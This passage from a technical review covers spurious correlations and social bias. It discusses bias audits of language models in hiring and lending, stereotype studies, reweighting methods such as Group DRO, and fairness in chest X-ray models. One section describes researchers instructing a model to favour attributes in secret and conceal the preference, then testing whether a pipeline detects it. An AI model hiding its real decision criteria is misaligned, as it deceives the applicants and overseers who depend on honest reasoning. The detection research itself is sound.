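where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that gives α′ when t = 1. With 50 concepts, α′ is 0.001. A concept would need a p-value below about 5 in 100 billion after a quarter of the applications, and below 3 in a million after half. The pipeline also gives up on a concept when its chance of ever reaching significance falls below 1%. The two rules save about a third of the cost of testing everything in full.

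The researchers tested seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The effects below are increases in the acceptance rate:

| What raised acceptance | Decision | Models affected | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | Hiring | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Female applicant | Loans | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Female applicant | Admissions | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
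| Signs that the applicant is Black | Hiring | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Minority race or ethnicity | Loans | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Minority race or ethnicity | Admissions | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |
| Proficient English | Loans | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal writing | Loans | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Fluency in Spanish | Hiring | 1 | 4.0 |

Racial bias and sensitivity to writing style can look alike in loan decisions, because a model can justify opposite decisions with the same financial facts. Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed an application from a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. It rejected the application when he was described as Caucasian, citing suspected fraud, and approved it when he was described as African American, citing his strong income. Gemma 3 27B rejected a casually worded request for a vacation loan as poor financial planning, but approved a formally worded request with the same figures.

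All the gender effects favoured women, and all the racial ones favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this. They also warn that other differences between the two versions could affect the direction of these effects.

About a third of the 95% confidence intervals include zero, which seems to contradict the significance tests. The intervals are probably too wide because the method used to compute them treats the two sets of decisions as unrelated samples, although they are paired.

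In a separate check, the researchers planted biases by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise 20 concepts, including gender, ethnicity and tone, and either to hide the preference or to state it. The pipeline caught 34 of 40 hidden biases and correctly dropped all 40 open ones. It missed the other six hidden biases because it counted related words in the financial reasoning as disclosure of the bias, particularly for ethnicity and religion.

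This is the best evidence that one tool can find both kinds of cue, with two qualifications. First, the prompt partly guided the search by asking the language model for things a biased person might secretly use and giving protected attributes as an example. Second, two of the three new cues are not clearly innocuous, since a person's English or Spanish can suggest where they or their family come from.

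Arcuschin and colleagues looked into this by comparing four languages on four models. Spanish raised hiring rates by 3.5 to 5.0 points, French and German had little effect, and Mandarin had a clear effect on only one model. They think the preference for Spanish is partly about ethnicity or culture, but each figure comes from only 200 pairs, and none of the effects passed the full test. Formal writing, the clearest innocuous cue in the table, affected only loan decisions.

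The pipeline also isn't a general test of fairness, because it discards any bias stated in a model's reasoning. In a follow-up test on hiring, proficient English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, far more than anything in the table, but the pipeline dropped it because the model's reasoning cited it 79% of the time. In university admissions, the pipeline likewise reported nothing for Grok 4.1 Fast, which often guessed applicants' race from their names in its reasoning and sometimes counted it in their favour.

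### Deciding which dependence is wrong

All these tests look for signs that a model's output depends on a cue, but deciding whether that dependence is wrong is a separate judgement. The ten patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed on CivilComments include both identity terms and derogatory language, which a toxicity classifier should respond to. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions and let the user decide whether it is unfair. For example, a lender might argue that a carefully written application suggests a careful borrower, but could hardly argue the same about the applicant's religion.

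The need for judgement is most obvious where there is no correct answer to compare with. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, had 23 language models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and the researchers recorded which other attributes the model added. They measured the strength of an association between a fixed attribute a and an added attribute b by its *lift*:

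lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

If 4% of all characters worked in finance and 10% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 2.5. The researchers kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2, which left 1,580.

Those 1,580 associations include "senior" with "retired" and "Jewish" with a financial profession. To separate harmful associations from harmless ones, Le Jeune and colleagues recruited 247 people in the UK. About eight of them rated each association from 1 to 5 on how strongly they agreed that it reinforces a harmful stereotype. They also said, separately, whether the pattern is common in the real world. The researchers counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4.

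By this standard, about 15% of the associations were harmful. Every model produced harmful associations, although leading models score nearly perfectly on multiple-choice tests of stereotyping. All 23 models associated non-binary characters with the arts and creative industries, and 12 associated Jewish characters with finance.

A different panel might have judged different associations to be harmful. About 90% of the raters were white, and people in the UK may not recognise a stereotype that is hurtful in India or Brazil. Le Jeune and colleagues chose raters from a single country because they expected a global panel to disagree more, and they regard their count of harmful associations as a minimum. The associations don't depend on the panel, so other researchers can have new people rate them without generating the stories again.

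Language models could do the rating instead, and Le Jeune and colleagues tried this with the same 23 models. The average model rating correlated with the average human rating at 0.62, but the models rated stereotypes involving gender as slightly more harmful than people did, and those involving education, employment or income as less harmful. Those last three attributes were among the most common in the harmful associations, so a developer who relied on the models' ratings would be most likely to overlook harmful associations involving some of the most common attributes.

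## Reweighting and retraining on benchmarks of both kinds

When developers decide that a model shouldn't rely on a cue, they usually give more influence to the training examples where the cue misleads. In Waterbirds these are the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land. In CelebA they are mainly the 1,387 blond men. Three methods of this kind are standard baselines, and their formulas are the same whether the cue is a background or a person's gender.

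The approach owes much to fairness research. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) wanted to keep a model's losses low for minority users even when the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group. They trained for the worst case over a range of possible mixes of users, a form of *distributionally robust optimization* (DRO). Two of them, Hashimoto and Liang, later worked with Sagawa on a version for known groups and tested it on images of birds. The hope now is for transfer in the other direction, with remedies developed on bird images working for people.

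### Group DRO

Group DRO replaces the average loss of ERM with the loss of the group that is doing worst:

θ_DRO = argmin over θ of max over g of (average loss of θ on group g)

If training simply switched to whichever group was worst at each step, it would be unstable. The algorithm instead keeps a weight q_g for every group and repeats three steps:

1. Measure the average loss ℓ_g of each group on a batch of examples.
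2. Multiply each weight by exp(η · ℓ_g), where η sets how fast the weights move, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted sum Σ q_g · ℓ_g.

If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, one step with η = 1 changes the weights to 0.27 and 0.73. A second step changes them to 0.12 and 0.88 if the losses stay the same. When the second group's loss falls below the first's, the weights start to move back.

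Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises its rare examples, because every group's training loss then falls close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined Group DRO with strong weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) or stopped training early. They also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant, because small groups tend to do worse on new data than in training. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

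### Just Train Twice

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) avoids this by using a first model's mistakes to roughly identify the rare groups. The developer trains a model with ERM, collects the training examples it gets wrong, repeats each one several times in the data, and trains a second model on the result. The first model has to be weak enough to still make mistakes on its training data. The developer still needs group labels for a smaller validation set, to choose settings such as the number of repetitions.

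The thousand photographs of waterbirds and landbirds show why this can work. A first model that always follows the background gets exactly the 50 mismatched photographs wrong. If each of these appears 19 times, there are 950 mismatched photographs and 950 matched ones, so the background is right only half the time. The bird cue is still right 90% of the time, so the second model does best by following it.

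### Last-layer retraining

Retraining the whole network may be unnecessary if it has already learned to detect birds and merely gives the background too much weight in its answers. *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues developed, freezes everything except the last layer and fits a new last layer h on data in which every group counts equally. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, write the quantity it minimizes as

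(1/|G|) · Σ_g (average of ℓ(h(φ(x)), y) over group g) + γ‖h‖²

where |G| is the number of groups, φ is the frozen part of the network, and the final term keeps the new layer's weights small. The method is cheap, and it needs group labels only for the data used to fit that layer. It can't help if the network never learned to detect the core feature.

### Scores on birds, faces and comments

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the three methods on three of the four benchmarks. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy. In this table, DFR fits its last layer on balanced training data.

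| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6% / 97.3% | 47.7% / 94.9% | 58.6% / 92.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% / 92.7% | 89.3% / 92.6% | 69.0% / 89.9% |
| JTT | 83.8% / 89.3% | 81.5% / 88.1% | 69.3% / 91.1% |
| DFR | 90.2% / 97.0% | 80.7% / 90.6% | 58.0% / 92.0% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 28 points on the bird benchmark and by almost 42 points on the face benchmark. This is good evidence that a method for reducing a model's reliance on image background can also reduce its reliance on gender, at least when the labels are mostly right and the developer has recorded the attribute. It is weaker evidence about harmful bias, since misclassifying blond men's hair color does little harm.

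The methods also rank differently on each benchmark. DFR nearly matches Group DRO on birds but falls behind JTT on faces, and on comments it does no better than ERM. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) also found that the best methods on one benchmark did poorly on another. They argue that some benchmarks don't meaningfully measure a method's quality, and advise developers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

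Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers run the methods. Wang and colleagues list 70.1% for DFR on CivilComments, 12 points above the figure in the table. That version of DFR fits the last layer on validation data instead of training data. They took their comparison figures from earlier papers that used different procedures, so small differences mean little. Jo and colleagues give no margin of error for JTT on CivilComments, so they probably took at least that figure from an earlier paper too.

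### Why the comments score lower

Group DRO did almost as well on CelebA, where the attribute is social, as it did on birds. CivilComments differs from both image benchmarks in several other ways that could lower the score, so the 69.0% alone does not show that the method copes worse with social bias.

Jo and colleagues use the version with sixteen groups, and the lowest of sixteen accuracies tends to be lower than the lowest of four. If group accuracies varied independently around 75% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the worst of four would average about 72% and the worst of sixteen about 70%. The groups also overlap, but Group DRO, as usually written, puts each example in only one group. A comment about Muslim women belongs to at least two groups, so the developer has to decide how to count it.

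Mentions of different identities also bias the classifier toward different labels. Jo and colleagues found that 31% of the training comments that mention Black people are labeled "toxic", compared with 9% of those that mention Christians. A classifier that flags comments more readily will catch more of the abuse aimed at Christians, but it will also flag more harmless comments about Black people. Worst-group accuracy measures whichever of these errors is more common.

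Noisy labels are another likely cause. Whether a bird is a gull is a matter of fact, but people disagree about whether a comment is toxic. If 20% of a group's test labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier scores only 80% on that group. Wrong training labels do further damage, because they produce high losses and Group DRO responds to high losses. Jo and colleagues tested this by flipping a random share of the training labels in the image benchmarks. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell steeply on both:

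| Training labels flipped | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 89.3% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 66.9% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 59.5% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 54.8% |

When one label in ten is wrong, Group DRO does about as badly on birds and faces as it does on comments, so a score near 70% need not have anything to do with social content. This doesn't prove that noise explains the CivilComments score, since human disagreement isn't random and nobody knows how many of those labels are wrong.

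A shortage of examples is a less likely explanation. The smallest group in CivilComments, toxic comments about religions other than Christianity and Islam, has 1,003 training examples, while the smallest in Waterbirds has 56.

Group DRO's gain on CivilComments, from 58.6% to 69.0%, may not come from weakening the identity shortcut. Koh and colleagues reached 69.2% by balancing toxic and non-toxic comments without using identities, so most of the gain may come from treating toxicity as less rare. A developer who took the gain to mean less bias against particular identities could be badly wrong.

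MultiNLI is the best comparison because it is also a text benchmark, but its negation words have no social content. Delzer and Bender note that Group DRO reportedly improves worst-group performance there too. Last-layer retraining is less successful. When Hill and colleagues used held-out data with the same mix of groups as the training data, ERM beat every version of last-layer retraining on MultiNLI. When they varied the mix, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. They explain this by citing an earlier finding that the best mix for MultiNLI gives extra weight to the majority groups. The success of these methods therefore seems to depend more on whether the data are images or text than on whether the correlation is innocuous or social, although four benchmarks are too few to settle this.

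### Why last-layer retraining works

Last-layer retraining had seemed to help even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. Earlier researchers called this a "free lunch". If the effect were real, developers could reduce social biases without recording anyone's race or gender.

Hill and colleagues first suspected *neural collapse*, in which a network's internal representations of each class converge on a single point during training. If most waterbirds are on water, that point would mostly reflect waterbirds on water. Representations of held-out photographs wouldn't have collapsed, so a new last layer might give a better boundary between the classes, with the widest possible margin on either side.

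The experiments didn't support this idea. The representations hadn't collapsed even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The new last layer moved towards the widest-margin boundary so slowly that it hadn't reached it after ten times the usual number of steps. The margin for a group also predicted accuracy on that group poorly.

They then varied the group balance of both the training and held-out data, setting the rare groups to between 5% and 100% of the size of the common ones while holding the total amount of data fixed. Retraining the last layer gave significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. Its results were also close to those of ERM trained entirely on data with the better balance. Across the different mixes, the correlation between the two methods' worst-group accuracies averaged above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments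 and between 0.7 and 0.8 on CelebA and MultiNLI. Each range includes one innocuous and one social benchmark, so the explanation doesn't fit one kind better than the other.

The free lunch turned out to be balancing that nobody had labelled as such. In the earlier work on Waterbirds, the held-out data came from the validation set, which is more balanced than the training set. Another method, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

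exp(−γ · p̂)

where p̂ is the probability that the first model gives to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example that the model gives a 10% chance of being right counts about 25 times as much as one it gives 90%. Rare groups contain more of the examples that the model finds hard, so they gain weight without anyone naming them. Hill and colleagues conclude that last-layer methods that work without group labels probably can't beat retraining on explicitly balanced groups. A developer who can't record race or gender therefore shouldn't expect to do better than one who can.

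The method of balancing the data also matters. Discarding examples from the larger groups was usually safe. When Hill and colleagues sampled the rare groups more often, or gave those groups' losses more weight, worst-group accuracy dropped dramatically during training on CelebA and CivilComments. Weighting the losses caused only a mild decrease on Waterbirds, so a developer who tested it only there would have had little warning of its effect on a classifier of faces or comments. But weighting the losses also failed on MultiNLI, so the failure isn't specific to social attributes.

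### Eight examples of the rare group

The standard benchmarks have at least dozens of training examples in each rare group, and hundreds of validation examples in most of them. Delzer and Bender tested the methods on their small datasets, which had only eight training images and two validation images in each rare group. They applied Group DRO and last-layer retraining to classifiers that had already learned the shortcut, and measured worst-group accuracy on large test sets:

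| Shortcut | Task | Uncorrected | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background brightness | Brightness of a small square | 1.8% | 50.3% | 4.8% |
| Boldness of a watermark | Smiling or not | 7.3% | 4.8% | 34.1% |
| Gender | Blond or not | 38.2% | 39.4% | 35.8% |

Neither method made a real difference for gender. Of the 165 blond men in the test set, Group DRO classified two more correctly and last-layer retraining four fewer. The watermark results were erratic. In a second version of the watermark dataset, with only one rare group, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 1.0% to 42.7% and last-layer retraining raised it only to 1.5%, whereas last-layer retraining did better in the table.

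With so little validation data, choosing between models is partly a matter of chance. Suppose one model correctly classifies about 80% of a rare group and another about 60%. On two validation images, the better model scores higher only 46% of the time, the two tie 39% of the time, and the worse model scores higher 15% of the time. When Delzer and Bender replaced the true group labels with imperfect automatic ones, some methods did better, which they attribute to unreliable model selection.

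Their version of last-layer retraining was also at a disadvantage because it used only 32 images, all of which the network had already seen in training. A comparison by Wang and colleagues suggests that reusing training images matters a great deal. They froze the same networks and fitted the last layer on balanced data from either the training set or the validation set. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8% with training data and 92.5% with validation data. On CelebA, the figures were 87.6% and 89.4%. They attribute the difference between the datasets to the size of the smallest training group, which has 56 examples in Waterbirds and 1,387 in CelebA. Group size can't be the full explanation, because the CelebA validation set has only 182 blond men and still gave the better result. The network had probably memorised some of the training photographs, which would make them a poor guide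 to new ones.

Delzer and Bender did find a method that helped with gender. A generative model edits a photograph until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher checks whether the hair colour has really changed. If it hasn't, the edited photograph joins the training data with its original label. This raised worst-group accuracy for hair colour from 38.2% to 52.1%, and from 40.6% to 67.9% in the version with one rare group. The teacher was a classifier trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so the method had information that the other methods lacked. With eight examples, gender was harder to correct than brightness, but new examples helped with both.

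### Balancing the wrong groups

All these methods require someone to choose the groups, at least for validation. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) shows that the obvious choice, the groups between which the model's accuracy differs, can make matters worse.

They built datasets with a label Y, a shortcut A and a second attribute S. A matched Y in 95% of the training examples with one value of S and 80% of those with the other. In data like these, a model that followed A would score 95% on the first group and 80% on the second, so it would seem to be biased with respect to S even though it doesn't use S. If the developer gives both values of S equal weight, A still matches Y 87.5% of the time, and even training only on the second group would leave it at 80%.

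They repeated the experiment on four datasets with different kinds of content and found the same patterns in all of them. In one, networks had to tell even digits from odd ones, with background colour as the shortcut and the digit's colour as the second attribute. In CelebA, gender was the shortcut for blond hair and smiling was the second attribute. In CivilComments, the shortcut was a mention of gender and the second attribute was a mention of religion. The fourth dataset contained chest X-rays.

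The table shows averages for Group DRO and a simpler method that samples each group equally often. Accuracy is for whichever value of S the model did worse on, and the gap is between the two values of S.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy on the worse value of S | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| S | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| A and Y | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
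| A, S and Y | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Balancing by S helped about as much as balancing random groups. Balancing the shortcut that caused the disparity between the two values of S did the most to reduce it. Across four mitigation methods and four datasets, grouping by S reduced overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. Alloula and colleagues conclude that a developer who doesn't know what causes a disparity may do better to leave the model unchanged.

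They explain the results by how closely weighting by each grouping can make the training data match a balanced test set. They measured the distance between the training and test data with a form of relative entropy, which is zero when the proportions are identical. The distance began at 0.527 and stayed there however they weighted the values of S. Weighting by A and Y reduced it to 0.113, and weighting by all three reduced it to zero. The distance closely tracked the models' accuracy, but calculating it requires knowing exactly how the training data are biased, which developers rarely do.

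This is an obstacle for work on social bias, because developers usually choose groups such as race and sex for ethical or legal reasons. These groups are sensible to measure but may be the wrong ones to balance if the model is responding to something else that differs between them.

Mistakes in the group records did less harm. Performance fell once more than 10% of the records were wrong, but balancing by A and Y still beat ERM even when half were wrong. Jo and colleagues found that performance was much more sensitive to errors in the labels the model is trained to predict. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different data.

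### When another shortcut takes over

The attribute a developer records may not be the one the model uses. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, note that the features a network relies on can depend on its architecture and even its random starting point. They also cite earlier work in which suppressing one shortcut amplified another.

The classifier of nurses and mechanics can illustrate how this happens. It relied on gender, which matched the occupation in 95% of its training photographs, over uniforms and tools, which matched in 90%. Suppose the setting, a hospital or a garage, matches the occupation in 92%, independently of gender. After the developer balances the data by gender, gender no longer predicts occupation, and the setting is the best single cue. The model is then about 92% accurate in all four combinations of gender and occupation, but it still doesn't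 use uniforms or tools, so it will label a nurse visiting a garage as a mechanic.

Here an innocuous shortcut has replaced a social one, which many people would count as progress. The reverse can happen just as easily. If the setting had been the strongest cue and the developer had balanced the data by setting, the model would have relied on gender instead, and a test that recorded only the setting would have shown an improvement. Each of the four standard benchmarks defines its groups by one kind of attribute, so none is set up to detect such a switch.

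### Raising the worst group or closing the gap

Group DRO tries to improve the group that is doing worst. Many definitions of fairness, including equalized odds, instead ask for groups to be equal. Suppose three moderation systems have these accuracies on harmless comments:

| System | Comments about Christians | Comments about Muslims | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 70% | 70% | 25 points |
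| Second | 92% | 85% | 85% | 7 points |
| Third | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

Moving from the first system to the third closes the gap by wrongly flagging more comments about Christians, without helping anyone who writes about Muslims. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. A developer who looked only at the gap would choose the third system, but one who looked at worst-group accuracy would choose the second. The second seems the right choice, unless equality matters enough for its own sake to justify wrongly flagging more of everyone's comments.

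However, worst-group accuracy doesn't rule out levelling down. The first and third systems get the same score, so a developer also needs the other groups' results or at least the average. The averages in Jo and colleagues' comparison are reassuring. Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 4.6 points on Waterbirds, 2.3 on CelebA and 2.2 on CivilComments, while worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 42 points.

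High worst-group accuracy limits how unequal the groups can be. If every group defined by label and attribute has an accuracy of at least w, no two groups' accuracies can differ by more than 1 − w. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 89.3%, so its error rates for men and women with the same hair colour differ by less than 11 points. Its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments is 69.0%, which allows a gap of up to 31 points.

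That guarantee concerns only the recorded labels. In the hiring example, the employer accepted all 500 qualified Greens but rejected 200 of the 500 qualified Blues. If those 200 had career breaks, a first model that ignores career breaks might accept everyone who is qualified. Measured against the employer's decisions, it would be wrong about 200 of the 700 rejected Blues, so its worst-group accuracy would be 71%. JTT would treat those 200 as hard cases and repeat them in training until a second model learned to reject people with career breaks. Worst-group accuracy would rise to 100% because the second model would reject 200 qualified people whom the first had accepted.

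Methods built to resist wrong labels can help, but they still need some correct labels. Jo and colleagues corrupted labels only in the rare groups, which resembles label bias more closely than random noise does. One existing method corrects each label by comparing it with those of similar examples. As the share of wrong labels in the rare groups rose from 10% to 60%, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5%, presumably because most of the similar examples had wrong labels too. Jo and colleagues' own method gives more weight to training examples that resemble a small reference set of correctly labelled examples from the rare groups. With 60% of the rare groups' training labels wrong, it still scored 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA. An ornithologist can supply the reference set for birds, but the employer would need someone to find out which rejected applicants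 could have done the job.

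## Medical imaging, where both kinds occur together

Each standard benchmark records one suspected shortcut, but a chest X-ray can contain several. It carries traces of the hospital that took it and of the patient's race, sex and age. A network trained to diagnose disease could use any of these traces, so researchers can study innocuous and social correlations in the same model.

### What an X-ray gives away

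Networks can identify which hospital an image came from almost perfectly. A classifier trained by Zech and colleagues correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from the NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without a mistake in 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so a model could use location to predict pneumonia even within one hospital.

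Their pneumonia model had an AUC of 0.931 on a mix of images from both hospitals, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. This is probably because recognising the hospital helps a model rank a Mount Sinai patient above an NIH patient, but doesn't help it rank two patients from the same hospital. Models for other diagnoses have similar problems. *Drop the shortcuts* cites evidence that COVID-19 detectors can rely on the markers on X-rays, and *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) cites evidence that classifiers for collapsed lungs do worse on images without a chest tube, as Zech and colleagues had warned they might.

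Neural networks can predict a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally can't do. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race and got AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, even at hospitals that had supplied no training data. They looked for an explanation but found none. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65.

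The signal also has no particular location, so it can't be cropped out the way a metal marker can. One ninth of the image was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, tried cropping X-rays to the lungs. On images from an outside hospital, the AUC for predicting race from a diagnostic model's internal representations fell from 0.623 to 0.593, with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. On images from the hospital that supplied the training data, cropping made no difference.

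None of this shows that a diagnostic model uses race. A network may represent race only because race correlates with other features required for its task.

### Encoding and missed diagnoses

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, ran the largest study of whether it does. They used six public collections of chest X-rays:

| Dataset | Place | Images | Share showing effusion | Includes race |
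|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 20.0% | Yes |
| CheXpert | Stanford, California | 222,792 | 38.6% | Yes |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 5.9% | No |
| NIH | Bethesda, Maryland | 112,120 | 11.9% | No |
| SIIM | Bethesda, Maryland | 11,582 | No label | No |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | 7.5% | No |

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on the Boston images, one for each combination of four diagnoses, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex with race), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. The diagnoses were effusion (fluid around the lungs), an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung and "No Finding", the label for an X-ray with no sign of disease.

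To measure how strongly a network encodes an attribute, the researchers froze the trained network, fitted a simple classifier to predict the attribute from the network's last internal layer, and used that classifier's AUC. To measure unfairness, they compared how often the network misses disease in two groups, which is one half of equalized odds. For "No Finding", they compared how often it labels a sick patient healthy.

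Networks trained in the ordinary way encoded all four attributes and had gaps on all of them. The gaps between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 reached 30 percentage points. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.82 for age and "No Finding", 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lungs.

These correlations are consistent with the networks using demographic shortcuts, but they don't prove it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a network may encode an attribute without using it. Differences in disease rates between groups could also produce gaps, and researchers still disagree about how much of the racial gap the model causes. When Yang and colleagues balanced the test data so that every combination of age and race had the same disease rate, some gaps shrank and others remained large. However,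 Sutariya and Petersen cite work by Glocker and colleagues in which racial gaps tended to disappear after adjustment for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

### Fair in Boston and unfair elsewhere

Several of the methods in the study, including Group DRO, come from research on spurious correlations. Another method, the *domain-adversarial neural network* (DANN), trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the main network's internal representations, while training the main network to make that prediction fail.

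Within the Boston data, an ordinary network's rate of missing an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Group DRO and DANN produced networks that closed this gap with a similar overall AUC, and results were similar for other diagnoses and attributes. This is better evidence than the CelebA results that fixes for spurious correlations can reduce a social bias, because missed diagnoses do serious harm.

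The fairer networks were worse in other ways. Among the models for "No Finding", those with smaller gaps in missed disease had larger differences in calibration between groups, so a predicted risk of 30% was less likely to correspond to the same actual risk in each group. Precision was also worse. Some of this is unavoidable, since equalized odds and calibration within each group generally can't both hold when disease rates differ between groups.

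The results were more disappointing when Yang and colleagues tested the Boston networks on images from other hospitals. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness carried over less reliably. Of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, five had a negative correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere, and three more had a weak one. The correlation for effusion and age was 0.98, so networks that were fairer in Boston were also fairer elsewhere. For collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race it was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

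For example, one network was trained on the Stanford images to predict "No Finding". On those images, it wrongly called sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points that a developer could not have foreseen from the Stanford results.

A developer with data from only one hospital may do best to choose the network that encodes demographic attributes least. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing among reasonably accurate networks, over 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and attribute. Choosing the network that encoded the attribute least gave smaller gaps between groups on the outside data than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original data. DANN, a method that removes demographic information, also gave smaller gaps on outside data than the other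 methods did. This is possibly because a network can equalize its errors at one hospital by offsetting one bias with another, and the biases stop cancelling out when the patients change. The evidence on race is thin because only the Boston and Stanford datasets include it.

Testing at another hospital is therefore less reliable for detecting demographic bias than for detecting the hospital shortcut. A patient's age is visible in images from any hospital, so a network that relies on it too heavily may do so everywhere and look equally accurate at each hospital.

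### Encoded, used and unfair

Recent work has mostly studied *foundation models*, large networks that developers train once on broad data and adapt to many tasks. These models have similar fairness problems. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that one such model underdiagnosed women, younger patients and Black patients across five datasets, and that its disparities were larger than those of board-certified radiologists.

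Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, separated what a model encodes from what its predictions depend on. They took the internal representations of 230,697 Boston X-rays, subtracted everything that a linear formula could predict from an attribute, retrained a simple diagnostic classifier on the remainder, and recorded how far its AUC fell. They did this for 24 attributes, including 20 other illnesses, and averaged over six models and ten findings:

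| Attribute | AUC for reading it from the model | Fall in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The models encoded sex best but depended on it least. The strength of the correlation between an attribute and a finding in the data explained about half of the variation in how much the models depended on that attribute, and the strength of encoding explained almost nothing more. This fits the shared mechanism well, because under that mechanism a classifier relies on race or heart failure, as it would on a background, to the extent that the attribute helps predict the label.

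Kim and colleagues also found that removing race reduced the racial gap in diagnostic AUC only from 0.071 to 0.070. They attribute the gap to differences between groups in how findings appear and how common they are, plus some noise from the smaller groups. That may be right, but the nearly unchanged gap is weak evidence for it, because the AUC within a group depends only on how the model ranks that group's patients. If a model lowers every Black patient's disease score by the same amount, it will miss more sick Black patients, but their ranking will stay the same. Removing race linearly mostly reverses such uniform shifts, so it could prevent missed diagnoses without affecting the AUC gap.

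Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, measured missed disease directly and got a different result. They removed the linear traces of age, sex and race from two foundation models' representations of Stanford X-rays. With the first model, the rate of patients wrongly called healthy had been 16.7 points higher for those under 40 than for the largest age group, and this gap fell to 5.4 points. With the second model, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with the first model, though with only three runs this could be chance, and it barely changed with the second. In NIH images, the pattern of gaps was different even before the traces were removed. There is therefore fair evidence that removing the traces narrows the age gap at Stanford, but no clear evidence that it narrows the race gap.

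*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared fixes on three datasets, including one of altered handwritten digits and one of chest X-rays in which patient sex was correlated with effusion. Rebalancing the data and also training the model to represent the shortcut separately from the disease worked most consistently across the three. On the X-rays, this combination did no better than rebalancing alone when the test data had the same correlation as the training data.

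### Testing for a shortcut

Comparing existing models can't show that encoding causes unfairness, because the models may differ in other ways. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, change the encoding deliberately and see whether unfairness moves with it. Their main example is a network that detects effusion in the NIH images, with age as the attribute:

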